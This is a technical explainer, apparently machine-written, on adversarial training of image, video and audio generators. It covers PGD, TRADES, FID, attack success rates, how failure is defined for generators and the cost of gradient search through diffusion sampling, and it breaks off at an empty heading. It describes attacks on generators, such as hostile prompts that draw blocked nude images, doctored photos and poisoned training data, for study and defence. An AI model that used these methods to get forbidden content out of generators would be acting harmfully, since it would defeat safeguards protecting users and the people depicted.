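# Adversarial training of generative models for images, video and audio, and its effect on output quality

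## Adversarial training and the generative models it is applied to

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model more reliable. An algorithm searches for inputs on which the model fails, the model trains on those inputs, and the search repeats on the updated model. Researchers developed the method in the 2010s for image classifiers, after they noticed that changes too faint for a person to see could change the label a classifier gave an image. Generative models, which produce images, video or sound, have a similar weakness. An odd prompt, a slightly altered source image or a small disturbance partway through generation can make them produce garbage or content that their makers meant to block.

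Training a generator on such inputs helps, but it can also make the ordinary outputs worse. Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2026), in *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?*, measured both effects on a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into an image by removing noise in many small steps. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, and scored it with FID, a distance between generated and real images on which lower is better. The ordinary model scored 7.2. When an attacker disturbed 250 of its 1,000 steps the score rose to 49.8, and when the attacker disturbed all of them it reached 243.4. An adversarially trained version held up much better, at 19.3 and 127.7. With no attacker present, though, it scored 28.7, four times the ordinary model's distance, and its images had smoother backgrounds with less clutter. (It did better under the light attack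 than under none, which is odd. Perhaps the disturbance put back some of the grain that the training had smoothed away.)

Adversarial training does not always reduce quality. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness*, used a related method to fine-tune a diffusion model of 64-by-64-pixel images from ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. With a five-step sampler, FID improved from 27.72 to 17.36.

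### The min-max objective and the inner search

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make a model's average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, L the loss, and S the set of changes δ that an attacker may make. S usually allows every pixel value to move by at most ε, the perturbation budget. For CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. The maximum inside the brackets is the inner search, which amounts to attacking the network. The minimum outside is ordinary training on the altered images that the search finds. If the inner maximum is small for an image,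 no permitted change to that image can fool the network. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so the reliability of this guarantee depends on how close the search comes to it.

The cheapest search takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to raise the loss, and then moved every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

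$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

A linear classifier shows why such tiny changes can have such a large effect. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image (32 by 32 pixels, three colours, values between 0 and 1) by a weight, adds up the products and labels the image "cat" when the total is positive. Let every weight have size 0.01, and let the total for some picture of a cat be 0.5. With a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, the search lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one. The total drops by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.96, to −0.46, so the classifier no longer labels the image "cat". Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the total by only about 0.02, because the increases and decreases it causes mostly cancel.

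Under the standard logistic loss, the attack raises the loss on this picture from 0.47 to 0.95, and adversarial training minimises the loss after the attack. It can do this by raising the totals of cat pictures well above the 0.96 that the attack subtracts, or by shrinking the weights, since the amount subtracted equals the budget times the sum of the weights' sizes. For a linear model, the one-step search finds the worst case.

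In a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves, so one large step can miss. The multi-step search, projected gradient descent or PGD, takes several small steps of size a and after each one pulls the image back inside the permitted set (the operator Π):

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{k} + a\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big)$$

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues searched for adversarial training images by taking seven gradient steps of 2/255 from a random starting point. To test this search, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based attacks will not find something much worse, though it cannot rule out an isolated bad point that gradients never lead to. The weights are then updated on the images the search finds, as if they were ordinary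 data. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but in practice the loss still fell.

Seven-step adversarial training adds seven forward and backward passes to every update, which makes one-step training attractive. At larger perturbation budgets, however, a network trained with one step can learn to resist one-step attacks while remaining defenseless against multi-step ones. Mądry and colleagues encountered this failure in 2017, and it still occurs. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that avoids the failure in only about half of its runs and needs an extra safeguard to be reliable. With the safeguard, the method classified 50.45% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. The only method that scored higher in the paper's comparison was a multi-step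 one that required several times as much computation.

### Clean accuracy and the TRADES loss

In the earliest results, adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with one-step adversarial examples, and its error on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. On photographs, clean accuracy did fall. In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues used classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network classified 45.8% correctly under a 20-step attack. Network size also affected the results, and small networks trained against a strong search for adversarial examples sometimes ended up giving the same answer to every image.

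Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, explained why the two goals can conflict with a toy case. Let the input be a single number, and let the correct label alternate between stripes exactly as wide as the budget. A classifier that gets every input right has a border within reach of every input, so an attacker can always win: its clean error is 0% and its error under attack 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and no attacker can make it do worse. In general, they showed, the error under attack is the sum of two parts:

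$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within the budget of a decision border. Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

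The first term encourages the prediction on the clean image to match the label. The second encourages the prediction on the perturbed image x′ to match the one on the clean image, whether or not that prediction is correct. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between them. On CIFAR-10 with a mid-sized network, raising it from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points (91.3% to 87.0%) and raised accuracy under attack by 18 points (26.5% to 44.7%). Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raised accuracy under attack by only 6.

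This split matters for generators because the stability term needs no label, only the model's outputs on an input and on a disturbed copy of it, and a generator can produce both. Briglia and colleagues therefore built their loss on TRADES, but they had to redefine stability to mean that the output shifts along with the disturbance instead of staying the same.

These accuracy figures are now out of date. As of July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in the survey *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) classified 93.6% of clean images and 75.3% of attacked images correctly. Its clean accuracy was still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, with half the perturbation budget, the strongest of the four models examined in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reached 79.7% and 62.3% on a sample of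 1,000 images. Robust accuracy measures behaviour only within the budget and does not guarantee the same behaviour outside it. The same study tested two robust classifiers on images generated to make them disagree. The classifiers predicted people's choices about as well as a coin toss, while the majority vote of other people predicted them more than 85% of the time.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

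Training a diffusion model starts by spoiling real images. Take a clean image x₀, draw random noise ε (from here on the symbol stands for noise, as diffusion papers use it, and not for the budget), and mix the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The step number t runs from 1 to T, often 1,000. The schedule value ᾱ_t, the product of per-step factors α₁ to α_t, starts near 1 and falls towards 0, so x₁ is almost the clean image and x_T almost pure noise. The denoising network ε_θ receives the mixture and the step number, and it learns to predict the noise:

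$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \epsilon\big\|^2$$

Generating runs the other way. The sampler draws x_T as pure noise and then applies the network again and again, each time subtracting a little of the predicted noise and adding a small fresh dose z:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right) + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;z$$

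These runs of the network are the sampling steps. Faster samplers take larger strides and need perhaps 5 to 50 of them.

Unlike a classifier, a diffusion model feeds its own output back in, so an error at one step becomes part of the input at the next. Wang and colleagues point out that this happens even without an attacker. In training, x_t is a real image with noise mixed in, but in sampling it comes from the network's previous, imperfect step, so the network meets inputs slightly unlike any it trained on. They prove that training against small worst-case disturbances of x_t is one way to close that gap. This explains their better FID scores and why the gains were large with few sampling steps, where the mismatch is worst.

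The effect of a prediction error depends on the step at which it occurs. Rearranging the mixing equation gives the clean image that a noise prediction implies, and an error in the prediction reaches that image multiplied by √(1−ᾱ_t)/√ᾱ_t. This factor is 1 at ᾱ_t = 0.5, halfway through the schedule in signal terms, and about 10 at ᾱ_t = 0.01, near the noisy end. Later steps can repair some of the damage, but a disturbance that would have little effect at the end of generation can change the whole layout of the picture near the beginning.

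### The parts of a latent diffusion model

Running every step on full-size pixels is expensive. A latent diffusion model works on a compressed code instead. Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open model that researchers often use for experiments, turns a 512-by-512 image (786,432 numbers) into a code of 16,384 numbers. It has four parts:

- The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, which the denoising network reads at every step.
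- The image encoder compresses a picture into the code. It works during training, and afterwards only when a user supplies a picture to edit or vary.
- The denoising network removes noise from the code, following the equations above with the code in place of the image.
- The decoder turns the finished code into pixels, once, at the end.

The same approach applies to video and audio. A video code also has a time axis, and many sound generators work on a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment.

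Engineers usually train these parts separately, and they can retrain one while freezing the others. An attacker can also target them separately, using a hostile prompt against the text encoder, a doctored photograph against the image encoder, or a change to the intermediate code against the denoising network. Hardening one part does little to protect the rest. For example, a text encoder that resists every hostile prompt does not stop a doctored photograph from fooling the image encoder. The decoder also limits how much changing the denoising network can affect the finest detail of the picture. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, probed a frozen decoder and found that small changes to the code had only a weak effect on such detail.

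### Two measures: FID and attack success rate

Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, FID, in 2017. To compute it, an evaluator passes a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones (50,000 is common) through Inception, an older image classifier, and records 2,048 internal features for each image. The evaluator then summarises each set by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, with r for real and g for generated:

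$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\,(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. A generator whose images are right on average but only half as varied as real ones therefore still gets a higher, and so worse, score. One of the metric's several weaknesses is that blurry images and reduced variety both raise the score, so the score alone can't distinguish between them.

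FID measures the output quality lost in making a model robust, and attack success rate measures the robustness gained. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an adversarial input produces the unwanted output. If 300 of 1,000 hostile prompts get a forbidden picture out of a generator, the rate is 30%. The rate depends on which attempts are counted. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of images correctly before a 20-step attack and 45.8% after it. The attack therefore succeeded on about 48% of the images the network had originally classified correctly, while the network was wrong on 54% of all images, and either figure could be reported as the success rate. The rate also depends on the strength of the attack. The same network classified 56.1% of images correctly against a one-step attack, so testing with that attack alone would have made it look ten points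 more robust than it was against the 20-step attack. For generators, a person or a detector must also judge whether a picture counts as unwanted.

### Two meanings of "adversarial training"

The same phrase has a second and older-established use in work on generators. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, two networks train against each other: a generator makes images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Ian Goodfellow was the first author of both the 2014 paper that introduced GANs and the 2014 paper on one-step adversarial examples, which has not helped to keep the terms apart. *ADT* (2025), a method for tuning diffusion models, shows the GAN objective in a form that looks much like the one for robust classifiers:

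$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta, \phi)$$

In GAN training, the maximum is over φ, the discriminator's weights, while in robust training it is over δ, a change to the input. GAN training does not search for inputs on which the generator fails, so it does not necessarily make the generator harder to attack.

The two methods can move image quality in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues, whose title uses the term "adversarial training", added a discriminator to an already trained diffusion model that works directly on pixels. The FID of one such model fell from 33.27 to 28.59, and the share of its images' power in the highest spatial frequencies, which carry fine texture, rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. By contrast, input-perturbation training by Briglia and colleagues smoothed texture away. GAN-style training is also the standard way to build the decoder of a latent diffusion model,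 so "an adversarially trained decoder" usually means one that produces sharp images, and the term doesn't imply resistance to attacks.

Recent papers still use "adversarial training" for both training against a discriminator and training on perturbed inputs. *Latent Diffusion-GAN* (2026) uses the term for the discriminator method and mentions adversarial robustness a few lines away, while Wang and colleagues added a footnote saying they meant perturbed inputs. When the meaning is unclear, the quickest way to tell is to check whether the paper's training objective is maximized over changes to the input or over the weights of a second network.

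## What counts as a failure when the output is an image, a video or a sound

The inner search looks for the input on which a model does worst, which requires a definition of "worst". That definition is simple for a classifier. A photograph of a horse still shows a horse after every pixel changes slightly, so the trainer can reuse the clean image's label and count a switch from "horse" to "deer" as a mistake.

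A generator usually has no correct label to check its output against. Millions of pictures would suit the prompt "a dog on a beach", so if a small disturbance produces a different dog on a different beach, the model has not failed. A speech generator can read a sentence faster, or with another intonation, and still read it correctly. But a recording that loses only the word "not" barely changes as a sound and now means the opposite. The size of a change in the output is therefore a poor guide to whether the model failed.

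### One perturbation, two models

Suppose a classifier assigns the label "cabin" to a photograph of a girl walking into a wooden cabin. If someone adds a faint perturbation to the photograph and the classifier then gives any other label, it has failed. Comparing the two labels is enough to detect the failure.

The second model is an image editor, and the user asks it to turn the scene into a boy in a blue shirt entering a brick house. The model produces a different boy and house from the perturbed photograph than from the clean one. It isn't obvious which edit is better, or whether either is a failure.

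Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, tested the editor's half of this example on Flickr8k, a collection of about 8,000 captioned photographs. They perturbed the photographs with PhotoGuard, a tool meant to protect pictures from AI editing by steering the editor towards an unrelated result. Stable Diffusion v1.5 then edited the clean and perturbed versions with the same prompts, and two automatic scores measured how well each edit fitted its prompt. For 54% to 68% of the images, depending on the score and the type of prompt, the edit of the perturbed photograph fitted the prompt at least as well as the edit of the clean one. Ordinary random noise had a similar effect. They suggest that the perturbation makes the intermediate code noisier, and that the editor fills noisy areas with whatever the prompt describes.

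*PREEMPT* (2026) instead measured how similar in meaning the edited picture was to the original. Scores averaged 0.729 for unprotected pictures and 0.453 for pictures protected with PhotoGuard, so by this measure the perturbation did a lot of damage. The two findings are compatible, even leaving aside differences in the edits tested, because an edit can move away from the original photograph and towards the prompt at the same time. Such an edit would satisfy a forger who wanted a convincing boy and brick house, but not a user who wanted a light retouch of a family photograph. Anyone who wants to train the editor against such perturbations has to choose between these standards before the search for perturbations can begin.

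### Small changes can alter the right answer

The example also oversimplified the classifier's case, because an attack can change an image enough that its original label no longer fits. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked CIFAR-10 images within the usual limit of 8/255 and showed people the ones that had fooled their best classifier. In one case, people no longer agreed that the picture showed a horse. From this small study, they estimated that the original label no longer fit about 10% of the attacked images. A classifier trained on such an image with its old label learns a wrong answer.

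Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, stated the underlying assumption formally. They imagine an oracle O that returns the true label of any input, or reports that the input has none. For a classifier f that labels x correctly, an adversarial example x* within a budget b satisfies two conditions:

$$f(x^*) \ne f(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le b$$

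Neither condition includes the oracle. Researchers can leave it out only if it gives x and every permitted x* the same label, so that O(x*) = O(x). Tramèr and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. For each digit, their program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it within the budget. An attack succeeded if more than 70% of a panel of people agreed on a new label. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the program changed the label of 21% of the digits at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When people altered the digits by hand at 0.4, 88% of the labels changed.

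One robust classifier came with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could move it from the correct answer. It agreed with the human panel on 60% of the program's altered digits and only 12% of the handmade ones. It disagreed with the panel because, as guaranteed, it kept its old answer for pictures that people now read as another digit.

A better measure of distance can't easily make the assumption hold. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a measure that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, a classifier could label an image just by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

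Human labels are slow to collect and somewhat noisy, so Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built a task in which a program can compute the correct label. Their Squiggles images are small drawings of curves, labeled by whether the curve crosses itself. Each drawing is generated from a short list of numbers, so the program can change the numbers, redraw the curve and recompute its label. A network trained on 66 million drawings classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. Changing the pixels by an amount that was hard to see cut this to 12.86%. When the attack instead changed the underlying numbers, so that every result was still a valid squiggle with a recomputed label, accuracy fell only to 94.8% at the most damaging setting. The remaining errors tended to lie near the true boundary, on curves that people also found ambiguous. Larger changes flipped more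 of the true labels, and without recomputation those cases would have been counted as the network's mistakes.

No program can compute the right answer for a photograph or a song in this way, so each definition of failure that researchers have proposed for generators uses something else instead.

### Three definitions for generators

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, studied autoencoders, models that compress a picture into a short code and then rebuild the picture from it. In their scenario, a sender compresses what looks like a picture of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder rebuilds it as a request for money. They also describe a surveillance system that stores compressed video, where an attacker could change what later analysis sees. Writing G for the whole model, d for a distance and y_t for the class that the attacker wants, their definition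 is:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{ORACLE}\big(G(x')\big) = y_t$$

The oracle now examines the output, which works only when outputs fall into natural classes and the model normally reconstructs an input in its own class. Digits meet both conditions. Faces have no natural classes, so Kos and colleagues did not use their classifier-based attack on a collection of celebrity portraits. The definition also misses outputs that are merely damaged, since a kitten reconstructed as a grey smear belongs to no target class. It also does not limit how much the input may change. The search keeps changes small but does not cap them, and in 2 of 12 attacked photographs of house numbers, the input itself had come to look like the target digit. Failure is easier to define for an autoencoder, whose correct output is its input, than for a text-to-image generator, which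 has no such reference.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, removed the classes altogether. They wanted to help painters stop diffusion models from imitating their work, and they reasoned that a model could not extract useful features from a picture it did not recognise as a real image. For a real image x and a model that assigns probability p_θ to images, they define the perturbation as:

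$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le b} \; p_\theta(x + \delta)$$

Nobody can compute this probability directly for a diffusion model. The training loss, however, comes from an upper bound on −log p_θ, so Liang and colleagues raise the loss instead. In the simplified notation used for the denoising network, the search becomes:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le b} \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\; t\big) - \epsilon\big\|^2$$

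The search takes small gradient steps, as PGD does, but draws fresh noise for each one. Liang and colleagues used 40 steps of 1/255 and capped the total perturbation at 8/255. In one test, a latent diffusion model learned a new "word" from small groups of airplane photographs and then generated airplanes from that word. Perturbing the photographs raised FID from 54.0 to 186.1. Precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble the reference photographs, fell from 0.659 to 0.037.

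The perturbation clearly worked, but a perturbed image would meet the definition even if every picture made from that image were excellent, so Liang and colleagues had to measure output quality separately. The definition also does not apply when a user supplies only a prompt. And raising an upper bound on −log p_θ does not prove that p_θ has fallen.

Probability under a model also differs from realism. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, found that diffusion models assign their highest likelihoods to blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, even when the training data contain no cartoons. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. In that collection of faces, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information the image held, as measured by the size of its compressed file. *Generating High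 Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) similarly reports that a flow-based model, a type of generator that can compute exact likelihoods, gave very high likelihoods to sketches and other images that its training data barely covered. An image can therefore be improbable simply because it is sharp and detailed, and a trainer who treated low likelihood as failure might well train a generator to produce blurry images.

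Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, put the improbability in the output. They attacked GAN generators, which turn a random vector z into an image. An attack succeeds when an ordinary-looking vector ẑ produces an image x̂ that should almost never occur:

$$G(\hat z) = \hat x, \qquad p_X(\hat x) \le \tau_x, \qquad \Pr(\hat z \notin \mathcal{Z}) \le \tau_z$$

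Here p_X is the distribution of the data the generator is supposed to imitate, 𝒵 is the set of normal input vectors, and both thresholds τ are tiny. The definition involves no original input or perturbation. Generators trained on CIFAR-10 closely reproduced images from unrelated collections. In every setting tested with this basic type of generator, at least 99% of the attacking vectors passed a statistical test for ordinary random noise. The concern behind the work was that someone could make a public image service produce offensive pictures. The definition covers that case only if offensive pictures are rare in the data. Pictures gathered from the web may include many of them, and a forbidden image would then not be improbable for a generator trained on that data.

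### Where the adversary acts and what goes wrong

Each definition covers part of the problem. Sorting failures by where the adversary acts and what goes wrong makes the gaps easier to see. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| The adversary changes | Forbidden content | Wrong content | Degraded quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Nonsense words get a blocked nude picture out of a generator | An odd spelling turns the requested dog into a cat | A padded prompt gives a video that flickers |
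| An input image or recording | A doctored photograph makes an editor add gore | A compressed kitten comes back as a request for money | A faint hiss in a voice sample makes the cloned voice crackle |
| The starting noise or an intermediate state | Chosen noise yields an offensive picture | A nudge at an early step rearranges the scene | Nudges at many steps leave smears |
| The training data | Planted pictures teach a generator a banned symbol | Altered digits teach it to draw digits that classifiers misread | Noisy recordings teach it to add noise |

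A judge can identify forbidden content from the output alone, but must compare the output with the request to identify wrong content. Judging degraded quality usually requires a reference, either the output that the model would have produced without the attack or a set of real examples. For video, the judge must also check the motion between frames, which can be impossible even when every frame looks fine.

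Only attacks on an intermediate state have a known correct output. During training, the noise mixed into the image is known exactly, so the correct prediction after a disturbance can be computed. Anything added to the noise becomes part of the noise that the network should remove, which is why Briglia and colleagues train the output to shift with the disturbance. Because the correct prediction is known, adversarial training is much easier for a single denoising step than for a finished picture.

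Altered training data call for a different defence because they damage the model before anyone uses it. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) trained a diffusion model on digits that an attack had altered to fool a classifier, and the model learned to generate new digits that also fooled the classifier. When only part of the training data had been altered, a similar share of the outputs did so.

A high-quality image can still be a failure if it copies a training image. *Finding DoRI* (2025) searches for text vectors that make diffusion models reproduce images from their training data. Fine-tuning against this search cut the memorisation rate from 1.00 to 0.21 after ten epochs, while FID barely changed, from 14.44 to 14.86. FID is not designed to detect copies, so the evaluators used a separate score that is.

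### The judge and its errors

A classifier's output can be checked against a label, but a person or a program has to judge whether a generator's output is a failure. People are more reliable judges, but they are too slow for a search that tries many candidates for every training example. Running the generator for each candidate already takes a lot of computation. In practice, the search uses a program as the judge, often another neural network with weaknesses of its own.

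Kos and colleagues trained a classifier on the autoencoder's codes and searched for perturbed digits that it would classify as zeros. The classifier labeled every perturbed digit a zero, but many of the reconstructed images did not look like zeros, so the attack had fooled the classifier more often than the generator. Classifying the reconstructed image instead of the attacked input was much more accurate, but still produced some errors.

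Even a fairly good judge can mislead training when real failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 perturbed inputs lead to bad outputs, and the judge catches 90% of these but also wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. It flags 45 real failures and 95 good outputs, so about two thirds of the "failures" are fine. Training on them pushes the generator away from acceptable pictures and narrows what it will produce. The inner search worsens this by looking for the inputs with the highest failure scores, which include the judge's worst mistakes. Missed failures also do harm. If a nudity detector overlooks drawings, the search gets no signal from them, and the finished model may still produce nude drawings while its measured attack success rate is close to zero.

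Two reasonable metrics can also lead to different conclusions about the same outputs. When Liang and colleagues cut the attack budget to 2/255, FID barely changed, from 54.03 to 54.49, which would mean the attack had failed. But precision fell by more than half, from 0.659 to 0.295. FID also compares sets of images, so it can't be used to judge whether a single output is a failure, as the inner search requires.

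A stability term like the one in TRADES can replace the judge, but it assumes that the output should never change when the input changes slightly. The risk is that the model ignores changes that matter, as Tramèr and colleagues' provably robust classifier did when it gave the same answer after the digit had changed. An image editor trained this way could learn to ignore faint differences between photographs, including those a user had made on purpose.

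## The cost of searching for the worst input through a generator

Once a trainer has decided what counts as a failure, the inner search looks for inputs that cause it. For an image classifier, each step of the search takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For a generator, the same step can take hundreds of passes, and computing it in the most direct way may need more memory than a graphics card has.

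### How input size affects the search

A colour image has three numbers per pixel, and a mono recording has one number per sample. If an attacker may move each of n numbers by at most b, the longest permitted change has the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries):

$$\|\delta\|_2 = b\sqrt{n}$$

The table applies the usual budget of 8/255 to inputs of several sizes. The audio row uses an image budget only for comparison.

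| Input | Numbers | Longest permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| 32×32 colour image | 3,072 | 1.7 |
| 224×224 image, a common ImageNet classifier input | 150,528 | 12.2 |
| 10 seconds of 24 kHz audio | 240,000 | 15.4 |
| 512×512 colour image | 786,432 | 27.8 |
| 5 seconds of 720p video at 24 frames a second | 331,776,000 | 571 |

In the linear "cat" classifier described earlier, the worst permitted change shifts the total in proportion to the input's length n, because every number's change pushes it the same way. Random noise of the same strength shifts it only in proportion to √n. The worst change therefore shifts the total about 55 times as far as noise does for the small image and about 890 times as far for the 512-by-512 one. Trying random changes becomes less useful as inputs grow, so the search has to rely on gradients.

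Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how image size affects real classifiers. They shrank photographs of vegetable seeds and food, and pictures made by ten AI image generators, to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They then trained 192 networks, each at a single size, and looked for the smallest mean squared change to the pixels that fooled a network on 90% of the images. Between 64 and 400 pixels, the change needed to fool the most robust network at each size fell about 6-fold on food, 15-fold on seeds and more than 20-fold on the generated pictures.

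That figure is an average per number, and the largest pictures have 39 times as many numbers as the smallest. The total length of the required change therefore rose by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.6, while the length allowed by a fixed per-pixel budget rose by a factor of 6.25, so the budget gave the attacker more room as the pictures grew. Forcing one chosen wrong label, which is closer to what an attacker wants from a generator, took two to four times the mean squared change at every size.

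The cause is unclear. Some theories hold that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable, but they assume that each class of images is spread fairly evenly through the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that the share of this space filled by real classes shrinks at least exponentially as images get larger, which contradicts the assumption. They leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

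### What separates a generator from a classifier

Input size alone does not distinguish generators from classifiers. An ImageNet classifier commonly takes about 150,000 numbers, while Stable Diffusion v1.5 works on a code of only 16,384. A larger input does not require more gradient computations either, because back-propagation, which computes gradients by working backwards from the loss, gives the derivative for every input number in one pass. That pass takes longer on a larger input, and storing one perturbation of the five-second video takes 1.3 GB at four bytes a number, but classifiers with large inputs have the same problems.

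A classifier returns a score for each class, and the search can compute the loss directly from those scores. A generator returns an image that another network usually has to evaluate, so the gradient must pass through that network too and, in a latent diffusion model, through the decoder. A classifier runs once, while a diffusion sampler may run its denoising network 50 times, each time on the result of the previous run. An ordinary classifier gives the same output for the same image, but a generator starts from new random noise each time, so a perturbation that ruins one image may do nothing to the next.

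### Back-propagation through the sampling steps

Let x_T be the starting noise, x₀ the finished image and J a score that is high when the image is a failure. Each sampling step turns x_t into x_{t−1}. The chain rule gives the gradient that the search needs:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_T} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_0}\cdot\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_1}\cdot\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial x_2}\cdots\frac{\partial x_{T-1}}{\partial x_T}$$

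The computer first runs the sampler forwards and scores the picture. It then works through the product from left to right, starting with the gradient at the finished picture and multiplying by each step's derivative, from the last step back to the noise. Each derivative depends on that step's activations, the intermediate values inside the network when the step ran. Ordinary back-propagation keeps every step's activations in memory until the backward pass reaches them, so doubling the number of steps doubles the memory needed for activations. In *You Only Look One Step*, Dou, Li and colleagues (2025) compare the result to a recurrent neural network, which repeatedly applies the same weights to its own output.

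Tracking the gradient takes a lot of memory even for small images. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2 GB diffusion model for 256-by-256 images needed up to 25 GB to track the gradient through only five steps. That is between 4 and 5 GB a step, so a 50-step sampler would need well over 200 GB at that rate.

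The long product can also make the gradient explode or vanish. If every factor increased the gradient by 10%, 50 steps would multiply it by about 117, and if every factor reduced it by 10%, only about 0.5% would be left. *My Face Is Mine, Not Yours* (2025), which perturbs photographs to stop face-swapping, reports that gradients through the whole diffusion process vanished, while *ADT* describes a tuning method whose gradients explode at the early sampling steps. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it can still work when the gradient's scale changes, but not when the gradient is so small that rounding errors determine the signs.

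One way to save memory is to back-propagate through only the last few of the generator's steps. Some developers do this when they fine-tune a generator to score well with an automatic judge, which involves the same chain of derivatives. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) explains that the full gradient is unbiased but takes a prohibitive amount of memory at scale, while the shortened version gives no signal about the earlier steps. In *Diffusion-DRF*'s (2026) tests on a video model, back-propagating through one step gave an overall quality score of 53.16 and used 56 GB. Four steps gave 55.38 and used 75 GB, but the gain from the fourth step was close to the ordinary variation between runs.

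Cutting the chain works there because the developers are changing the weights, and the same weights are used at every step. It does not work for an inner search over the starting noise, because the noise affects the picture only through the chain, and cutting it makes the gradient exactly zero. A search over prompts does a little better, since the network receives the prompt at every step. But the gradient would capture only the prompt's effect on the last steps, after the earlier ones have settled most of the layout.

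### Gradient checkpointing

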